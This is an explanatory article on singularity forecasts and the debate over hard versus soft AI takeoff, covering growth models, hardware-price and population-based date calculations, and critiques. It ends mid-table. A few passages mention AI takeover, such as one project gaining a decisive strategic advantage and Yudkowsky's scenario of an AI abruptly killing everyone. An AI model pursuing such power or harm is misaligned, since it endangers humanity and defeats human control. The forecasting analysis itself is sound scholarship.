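# Singularity predictions for the 2030s and 2040s, and the debate over hard and soft takeoff

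## What the singularity means, and what makes a takeoff hard or soft

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines more intelligent than people drive technological change faster than humans can predict or control it. The best-known forecasts put it in the 2030s or 2040s. Most of them rest on a feedback loop in which people build an artificial intelligence (AI) that can do research, the AI helps design a more capable successor, and the successor contributes even more to the next design. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and researchers disagree about how long it would last. A hard (or fast) takeoff would take minutes to months, too little time for institutions to respond. A soft (or slow) takeoff would take years or decades and pass through stages that everyone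 could see.

Neither "singularity" nor "takeoff" has one agreed meaning, and some of the quarrels over them turn out to be quarrels over definitions.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a finite value. For example, in y = 1/x, y grows past any limit as x shrinks toward zero, and y has no value when x is zero.

The earliest known use of "singularity" for human history is a sentence in an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician about the acceleration of technology and of changes in the way people live. He wrote that this acceleration seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and paraphrased it, so how much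 of the wording is von Neumann's is unknown. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, made superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman intelligence, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He took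 the runaway mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design still better machines. Vinge expected this to happen so quickly that he asked what the world would look like a day or two afterwards.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word a milder sense. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, the singularity is a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, and he saw this period as the steep part of a very old exponential trend. He even read that trend into Ulam's sentence, which mentions acceleration but not its mathematical form. In Kurzweil's account, growth rates stay finite, but the change would look like a break in history to people who had not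 enhanced their own minds.

### Three senses

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted these usages into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a strong claim in each.

One school, accelerating change, holds that each technological advance speeds up the next, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much the future will differ. The strong form of this view adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict the date when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky placed Kurzweil in this school.

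Vinge's school holds that there is a horizon past which prediction fails. Its core claim is that minds better than ours will make a future different in kind from anything we know. Its strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, just as you could not know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move unless you played as well as it did. The strong claim goes too far, because a weaker player who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that Deep Blue will win.

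The last sense is the intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky credited to Good and himself. The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form, the loop also runs away. Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) before it meets physical limits.

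As Yudkowsky pointed out, the core claims support one another, but the strong ones contradict one another. Anyone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099 assumes that the years after superhuman AI are predictable, which contradicts the strong horizon claim. They also assume that superhuman researchers would not change the trend, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. So a date calculated from a smooth trend is little evidence for a sudden explosion at that date, though people often present the two together. Yudkowsky also called the horizon the original meaning, saying that Vinge coined the word, but Ulam's obituary is decades older and describes both acceleration and a horizon.

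### Arrival, speed and concentration

Disputes about takeoff mainly concern the singularity in the sense of an intelligence explosion. They conflate three separate questions: when human-level AI will arrive, how fast AI will improve after that, and whether one project will get far ahead or the whole world will advance together. Human-level AI here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks as well as people, though definitions vary among surveys and forecasters, and this alone can change a predicted date.

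A soft takeoff is a slow one, but it need not come late. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2060 followed by a one-week takeoff, or human-level AI in 2028 followed by a fifteen-year takeoff. Speed and timing were confused in a discussion published by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had written that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner, because weaker systems already matter a great deal before superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later. Both claims hold, because Christiano was counting back from superintelligence and Yudkowsky was counting forward from 2021.

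The speed of a takeoff also doesn't settle how concentrated power becomes, though these two are more closely linked. Christiano described the fast-takeoff view as one in which whoever builds the first real human-level system gains a decisive strategic advantage. A very short takeoff makes that more likely, since rivals have no time to catch up. But five closely matched companies could all go through a fast takeoff within the same month without any of them gaining that advantage. Power could also become concentrated in a slow takeoff, if a single government project with most of the world's chips pulled steadily ahead over ten years.

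### How to measure a takeoff

The speed of a takeoff matters because it affects how much time people have to respond. According to a textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, a slow takeoff gives developers and governments time to find and correct faults in their safety methods before AI becomes much more powerful. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a fast takeoff would force institutions to make decisions far faster than they were designed to.

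In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The usual division into hard and soft splits his moderate category in two. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, noted that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. Without a clear start and end, a takeoff's duration is hard to measure.

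In a 2018 blog post, Christiano proposed an alternative definition that relies only on economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, an economy takes more than 23 years to double. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would be faster than the world economy has ever grown.

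The test measures how abrupt the change is. Kokotajlo applied it to the past by asking whether the world economy had ever doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. In estimates of world output going back to prehistory, he found two cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, less certainly, one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. Records for the oldest periods are thin, so both cases are uncertain.

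Yudkowsky accepted the test grudgingly. He did not expect a four-year doubling to come first, but he did not expect spectacular growth figures either. In his main scenario, the economy grows at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone. The test would count that as a fast takeoff only if "output" included the conversion of the solar system into something else. This is a real defect in the definition, because the most extreme kind of hard takeoff would not show up in economic statistics.

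Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would go from there to doing all human jobs in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. Many readers would call this a slow takeoff, a label Davidson considers a misnomer. Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI, so by his definition it would last a year or less.

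Davidson's forecast is also gradual, but gradual change can still be fast. The blog compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. Yudkowsky similarly remarked that an almost-critical pile existed only an hour before the first critical nuclear reactor.

To see how far the definitions can diverge, suppose a company builds human-level AI in year 0 and it improves by visible stages until superintelligence arrives in year 5. Judged by elapsed time, this is a soft takeoff. The effect on world output depends on how quickly businesses adopt the systems. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which AI barely affects the economy until it is about to transform it. In a simple model from a reply to the post, if AI can fully substitute for people, world output is human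 output plus AI output, and the result of Christiano's test depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three each year. The table holds human output at 100 and compares AI output tripling each year with AI output growing tenfold.

| Year | AI output, tripling yearly | World output | AI output, tenfold yearly | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.01 | 100.01 |
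| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 0.1 | 100.1 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 1 | 101 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 10 | 110 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

When AI output triples each year, the first one-year doubling of world output runs from year 4 to year 5. In the four years before that, world output grows from 101.2 to 200, just short of doubling, and growth in human output of even half a percent a year makes up the difference. The takeoff is therefore soft by Christiano's test as well as by elapsed time. When AI output grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling begins about five weeks after the year-3 mark, when world output is only 12 or 13% above its level four years earlier. This takeoff is hard by Christiano's test, even though the same machines arrive on the same dates.

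A takeoff can also be slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Bostrom's. Weak AI systems might spread through the economy and double world output in four years, and then one laboratory's system might go from human level to superintelligence in a week.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The type of growth curve matters a good deal for takeoff, though people often call any steep curve exponential. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The three quantities below all start at 100 and initially grow by 10% a year.

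| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 200 |
| 8 | 180 | 223 | 500 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 199 | 269 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 272 | no finite value |

The exponential quantity doubles every 6.9 years, while the hyperbolic one doubles in 5 years, then in 2.5, then in 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit within ten years. In year 5 the two are still fairly close, and an observer with noisy data might struggle to tell them apart.

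Only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil explains the word with the example of 1/x, but the growth he describes is exponential, and in places "double exponential", meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Such curves become extremely steep but have a finite value on every date. He also writes of a "knee of the curve" where exponential growth turns explosive. An exponential curve has no such point, because its percentage growth is the same everywhere, and changing the scale of the vertical axis moves the apparent bend.

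All three columns come from one equation, dx/dt = k·x^p, where x is the quantity, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a constant. Growth is linear when p = 0 and exponential when p = 1, and p = 2 gives the hyperbolic growth in the table. Economists call the exponent p an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which the speed rises when x rises by 1%.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) bases its definitions on this number. Its x is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power developers need to train an AI system to a given level. If the elasticity is below one, progress continues at a falling percentage rate and the process fizzles out. Growth is exponential only if the elasticity is exactly one. If it is above one, the result is what the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed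 up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power for training. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

If the elasticity stayed at any fixed value above one, the acceleration would end in an explosion, because the equation then always has a finite end date. But the elasticity can fall as ideas become harder to find or as chips, data or human judgement run short, so acceleration does not always lead to an explosion. For that reason, Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines can design better machines. They also define a separate condition, R&D automatability, which holds when AI can make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. A company could have such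 systems and still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption.

Most writers on AI use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a feedback loop in which AI improves AI ever faster, without implying that progress becomes infinite. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, for example, uses the term for rapid and accelerating progress. It distinguishes the types by what AI has to improve: software alone, software and chip designs, or software, chip designs and the factories that make the chips.

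The looser sense is more useful for judging whether a takeoff would be hard or soft. A process that followed the hyperbolic column for nine years and then ran out of chips would never have come near infinity, but it would still have grown tenfold, with more than half of that growth in the ninth year.

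## Dates calculated from computer hardware

The best-known dates for the singularity come from the falling price of computing power. A forecaster estimates how many calculations per second the human brain performs, extrapolates how much computing power a fixed sum of money will buy in later years, and finds the year when that sum buys one brain's worth. The method fits in a line:

year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(computing power needed ÷ computing power the money buys at the start)

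The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come, so an error of a factor of 1,000 in the brain estimate changes the answer by only about ten doublings. Ten doublings take ten years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, and 25 years if it doubles every two and a half. The formula predicts only when the hardware will be available, and much of the criticism of these forecasts concerns whether anyone will know how to program it by then.

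### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with robot vision programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion before it passes an image to the brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) counted about a million detections per image and ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

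The last multiplication is the weak step because it relies on every cubic millimetre of brain doing as much computation as a cubic millimetre of retina. Moravec put the number of neurons at 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. Scaling by those counts would have given a ratio of 1,000 and an answer a hundred times lower. He preferred volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones.

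Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions per second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do the same, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Since Deep Blue played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, the numbers agree if Kasparov's brain worked at one-thirtieth efficiency when he played chess. Moravec called that plausible but had no measurement of it, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

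A laptop that Apple sold in 1999 for $1,600 executed just over 500 MIPS, according to Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, so $1,000 bought about 310 MIPS. Matching the brain at that price, which requires 100 million MIPS, would take a little over 18 doublings. Moravec thought that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Computers would match the brain in 2017 if capacity doubled every 12 months, in 2026 if it doubled every 18 months and in 2036 if it doubled every two years. Moravec himself forecast that home computers would have this power before 2030.

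The predicted date depends heavily on the $1,000 budget. Moravec expected supercomputers to pass the brain's power within about a decade of 1998, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Yet in the same paper he expected supercomputers to train programs that manufacturers would then copy into many cheap robots. The price of a supercomputer is a poor reason to wait if the programs it trains can be copied a million times.

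In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounted how his predicted dates had changed considerably. In 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹² operations per second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a matching machine in about ten years. In *Mind Children* (1988) he raised the estimate to 10¹³ and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. In *Robot* (1999) he raised it again, to 10¹⁴, and cut the budget to $1,000. Those two changes required nearly seven more doublings of computing power per dollar, but computing costs had fallen so quickly in the 1990s that he still predicted "about 2030".

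Moravec argued that weak hardware had held back AI software. From 1960 to 1990, the computers available to AI programs stayed at around 1 MIPS, while general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold. After 1990, the power available to researchers began to double every year, and programs that read text and drove cars long distances started to work. He still allowed time for software development. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that machines with 10¹⁴ instructions per second would begin to rival human intelligence by 2050, two decades after the hardware became cheap.

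### Vinge's thirty years

In 1993, Vinge wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He based this largely on the trend in computer hardware, citing Moravec, and did not calculate the brain's computing power himself. AI enthusiasts had already been promising the same thing for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

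He also reported that experts disagreed widely about the brain's computing power. At a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992, a minority thought that the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that parity was 10 to 40 years away, or between 2002 and 2032. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most scientists believe, so computers could be short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, computers would close a 1,000-fold gap in 15 years and a ten-billion-fold gap in 50.

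Vinge thought that a shortfall of that size might rule out a singularity. Engineers would then be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, so the hardware trend would start to level off in the early 2000s. Even if the brain were simpler, he expected many false starts in developing the software, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

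### Kurzweil's calculation for 2045

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his claim that measures such as chip speed and cost-effectiveness grow exponentially, and that their growth rate does too. He concluded that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate when he wrote.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil applied this idea to computing power per dollar. Moore's law instead concerns the number of transistors on a chip. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), which extends Kurzweil's curve, points out that customers buy speed and storage, not transistors. A curve of speed per dollar can therefore include machines older than the chip.

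Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the singularity to follow in 2045. In the test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a person. Kurzweil has made a bet on the 2029 prediction, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Kurzweil derived the 2045 date from a short calculation in his 2005 book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs that calculation. The table shows the arithmetic, with computing power in calculations per second.

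| Line of the calculation | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| World spending on computation per year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Number of $1,000 purchases per year | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| New computing power per year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| All living human brains together | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| New computing power as a multiple of all brains | 1 | 1 billion |

The world spent a little over $100 billion a year on computing when Kurzweil wrote, and he considered a rise to $1 trillion by 2030 conservative. He estimated that new computing power in the early 2030s would be between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ calculations per second, and the table uses the lower figure. His figure for all human brains is equivalent to roughly 10¹⁶ calculations per second for each person, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. The billionfold multiple comes from his projection that in the mid-2040s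 one $1,000 machine would match all living people, and the world would buy a billion of them a year.

AI Impacts could find no reason why the world would be transformed in the mid-2040s, when a year's production of computers would be a billion times as powerful as all of humanity, but not in the early 2030s, when the two would be equal. Kurzweil judged the earlier change not profound enough. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil 2006) explains that he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see. His curve contains no such point, so he had to pick a threshold, and a reader who picked a lower one could get 2032 from the same inputs.

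AI Impacts also noted smaller gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He compared the computers produced in a year with all the brains in existence, when he should have counted all the computers in existence, though this matters little if computers last only a few years. He argued that machines would be better than brains because they are more accurate and can run constantly at full capacity, but these advantages alone do not make machines better overall.

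### How far the date moves

The computing power that $1,000 buys must grow almost fivefold every year to get from 10¹⁷ in about 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045. Actual growth is far slower. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* puts it at about 49% a year for AI chips (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling about every 21 months. Nvidia's GB300, for example, delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100 at about 5.5 times that chip's 2016 launch price, making it about 37 times as cost-effective.

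Growth was faster in the 1980s and 1990s, when computing power per dollar rose about tenfold every four years, or 78% a year, according to a long-run price series described by AI Impacts. The two series cover different machines, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but under the law of accelerating returns there should be no slowdown.

Google's TPU v6e offers the most computation per dollar of the chips Epoch AI lists, at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. If an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight bit-operations, $1,000 buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ such operations per second. This already exceeds Moravec's figure for the brain, though comparing a chip's peak rate at simple arithmetic with the instructions he counted favors the chip. Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁷ is about 220 times what $1,000 buys now. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, reaching it would take 13 or 14 years,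 which would move his milestone from the early 2030s to the end of that decade.

Prices also depend on profit margins, not just engineering. Most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, which charges a relatively high margin, so the average purchase is worse value than Google's chip. Purchase prices also exclude electricity, cooling and buildings, so Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a similar series for graphics processors (GPUs), leaves out those costs.

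Some of Kurzweil's readers think his curve still holds. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a LessWrong post, adds one graphics card, AMD's RX 7600, to the original plot and finds a consistent trend from 1900 to 2023. Its author knows the estimates of a two-to-three-year doubling but considers them poor guides to the future. But one point on a chart that spans more than a century is weak evidence about the current rate. A graphics card also reaches its full speed only on work that it can split into many parallel pieces, and the switch from ordinary processors to graphics cards can raise the curve only once.

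The next table uses Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁷ for 2032, holds spending at a trillion dollars a year, and varies the growth rate after that. The last column assumes that matching the brain takes 1,000 times more computing power than he thought. The slowest rate, a doubling every 2.32 years, is the historical trend for ordinary processors in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*.

| Growth in computing power per dollar after 2032 | Kurzweil's threshold | With a brain estimate 1,000 times higher |
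|---|---|---|
| Almost fivefold a year (implied by Kurzweil) | 2045 | 2049 |
| Doubling every year (Moravec's rate for the late 1990s) | 2062 | 2072 |
| Tenfold every four years (1980s and 1990s) | 2068 | 2080 |
| 49% a year (recent AI chips) | 2084 | 2101 |
| Doubling every 2.32 years (ordinary processors) | 2101 | 2124 |

If Kurzweil underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of 1,000, his dates would be only four years later at his own rate of growth, but 17 years later at the measured rate of 49% a year. If he overestimated it by the same factor, they would be earlier by as much. The growth rate matters far more, since replacing his with the measured one delays the singularity by about four decades, even if he was exactly right about the brain. At the measured rate, a tenfold increase in spending would recover only about six of those years.

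The best defence of 2045 now rests mainly on gains in algorithmic efficiency, which Kurzweil's calculation leaves out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of these gains, in which the computation required for a given result halves every six to eight months. Combined with the 49% annual gain from hardware, this means that the results a dollar can buy grow four to six times each year, which is about the pace Kurzweil needs. However, the gains would have to continue for two more decades, and the estimates are for language models and include no comparison with the brain.

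### The complexity brake

Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil called hardware necessary but not sufficient and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year, and he thought working models would follow closely. AI Impacts objected that he never derived a date from this, so his calculation gives no reason to expect the software to be ready on time.

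Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized this part of the forecast in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) outlines their argument. Human-level software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch, and they expected none of these by 2045. They argued that copying a brain requires a good understanding of how its parts behave, which scientists lacked, and that AI research was not improving exponentially. They also proposed that a "complexity brake" slows efforts to understand the brain, because the more researchers learn about it, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. If so, better scanners would produce more data, but progress toward a working theory would not keep pace.

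They also denied that the law of accelerating returns is a law, writing that such trends "will work until they don't". In *Appendix L*, Bess makes the same point using the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which stops doubling when it has used up its fuel or blown it apart.

Within days, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was mocking. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that quotes both sides at length, includes Kurzweil's argument that computing power per dollar follows a smooth path although no single project is predictable. He compared this to a gas, whose behaviour can be predicted very precisely from the laws of thermodynamics even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. The comparison makes computing look too predictable, because a gas has an enormous number of molecules whose deviations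 cancel out, while a small number of chipmakers all face the same physical limits.

His argument about technologies reaching their limits was stronger. As engineers in the 1950s approached the limit of how small they could make vacuum tubes, research money moved to the next technology. Moravec had described a similar case in the mid-1970s, when experienced engineers warned that chips with details 3 micrometres wide were close to the limit. Progress then sped up. These episodes are good evidence against claims that the trend is ending, but they do not establish how fast it will continue, and a lower growth rate is enough to make a predicted date wrong.

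Kurzweil responded to the complexity brake by arguing that the brain's design must fit in the genome, which he put at tens of millions of bytes after removing repetition. In an earlier exchange, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he had estimated that a full list of the brain's connections would contain a million times more information than the genome. He attributed the difference to growth that starts out partly random and then organises itself through experience. The brain must therefore contain a great deal of repetition, including about a billion similar pattern recognisers in the cortex. This limits how much design there is to discover, but the design could still be hard to discover, just as a short password can be hard to guess.

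AI Impacts judged in 2015 that neither side had the measurements to settle the matter. Since then, developers have made most of their progress by training large neural networks on text, with little help from brain scans. This approach most resembles the third of Allen and Greaves's routes, building AI from scratch, which they thought unlikely to advance fast. Kurzweil wrote in his reply that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into the brain, and that remark describes later progress better than his own plan to reverse-engineer the brain does. Slow progress in neuroscience would therefore delay AI less than either side supposed in 2011.

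John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's adviser, had a more basic objection. In the 1970s he told Moravec that computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas, joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. He still thought so in Sawyer and McCarthy's *The Reality Club* (2002), where he agreed with Kurzweil that human-level AI would come but refused to put a date on it. He wrote that it might take five years or 500, because nobody can predict when a conceptual advance will come. If he was right, even an accurate forecast of computing prices can't tell us when AI will arrive.

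### The dates side by side

Hardware-based forecasts cluster between the late 2020s and 2050, but they are not independent. Vinge relied on Moravec's work, and Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated from much the same price history. The forecasts also predict different events, as some concern only the hardware and others concern what the machines can do.

| Forecaster | Date | What is supposed to happen | Source |
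|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | About 2020 or 2030 | A $10,000 computer performs 10¹³ operations per second | *Mind Children*, as recounted by Moravec in 2004 |
| Moravec | Before 2030 | Home computers reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second, his estimate for the brain | Moravec, 1998 |
| Majority at the 1992 workshop | 2002 to 2032 | Computer hardware matches the brain | Vinge |
| Vinge | 2005 to 2030 | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence | Vinge |
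| Kurzweil | 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test | AI Impacts |
| Kurzweil | Early 2030s | A year's new computing power equals that of all human brains | AI Impacts |
| Kurzweil | 2045 | A year's new computing power is a billion times that of all human brains | AI Impacts |
| Moravec | By 2050 | Robots start to rival human intelligence | Moravec, *Rise of the Robots* |

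## Dates calculated from centuries of population and economic growth

Other forecasts are based on the long record of world population or world output rather than on the brain. Over thousands of years, both grew faster as they became larger. A hyperbolic curve fitted to such a record reaches infinity on a specific date.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*:

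N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero 87% of the way through 2026, on Friday, 13 November. Until then, each doubling of the population takes about half the remaining time.

Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they become crowded, because the animals compete for food. The three engineers suggested that because people communicate and can act together, a larger human population might cope better with nature and grow faster. They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so naming the day was a joke. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not believe that humanity would breed itself to infinity, and he used the equation to get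 attention.

| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Annual growth the formula implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |

For thirty years the real population was larger than the formula predicted. A 1987 follow-up in *Science*, listed on Umpleby's website, was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. But Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the growth rate had already peaked, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and has since fallen by half. Population size responds slowly to a change in the growth rate, so the formula still seemed accurate for about 25 years after its central assumption had stopped being true.

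*End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust the curve, attributes the failure to the lack of any limit on resources in the model. But the acceleration stopped because fertility fell as people became richer, not because of famine or shortage. An economic model published in 1993 explains why fertility should fall as incomes rise.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the hyperbola an economic mechanism. An idea costs the same to invent whether ten people use it or ten million, and one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and all of them benefit from each one. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population:

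growth rate of technology = g × p

Here p is population and g is research productivity per person. The other half of the mechanism comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, when better technology raised incomes, people had more surviving children until crowding on the land pushed income back to its old level. If land accounts for a third of production, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. With a for the share of labour and 1 − a for the share of land, this gives:

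growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − a)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, which is almost exactly von Foerster's formula. The curve would still reach infinity if ideas became harder to find, so that each invention added a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate would then rise with roughly the two-thirds power of population.

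Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. If technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population, he should have found no such relationship.

He also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut several regions off from one another. If the regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. Kremer set his model to match the Old World's population density in 1500 and calculated what it implied elsewhere.

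| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Density in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 | not calculated |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars, mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The four surviving regions had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order at random. This is decent evidence that population matters for invention, but the regions are few and differed in climate and soil as well as size. The model also puts the population density of the Americas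 at less than a sixth of the real figure.

In Kremer's model, population never becomes infinite, because it can only grow so fast. As technology accelerates, births eventually fail to keep up and income per person rises. Above some income, parents choose to have fewer children, partly because higher wages mean they give up more income for the time they spend raising them. Population growth then slows even though technology is still improving, and the hyperbolic growth ends.

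### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The record might also consist of a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* treats it as undisputed that growth has been by far the fastest since the Industrial Revolution, but leaves open whether this came from continuous acceleration or a new mode of growth.

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the second possibility in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He fitted three exponential curves to two million years of estimated world output, allowing one curve to replace another suddenly or gradually. For comparison, he added the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years.

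| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
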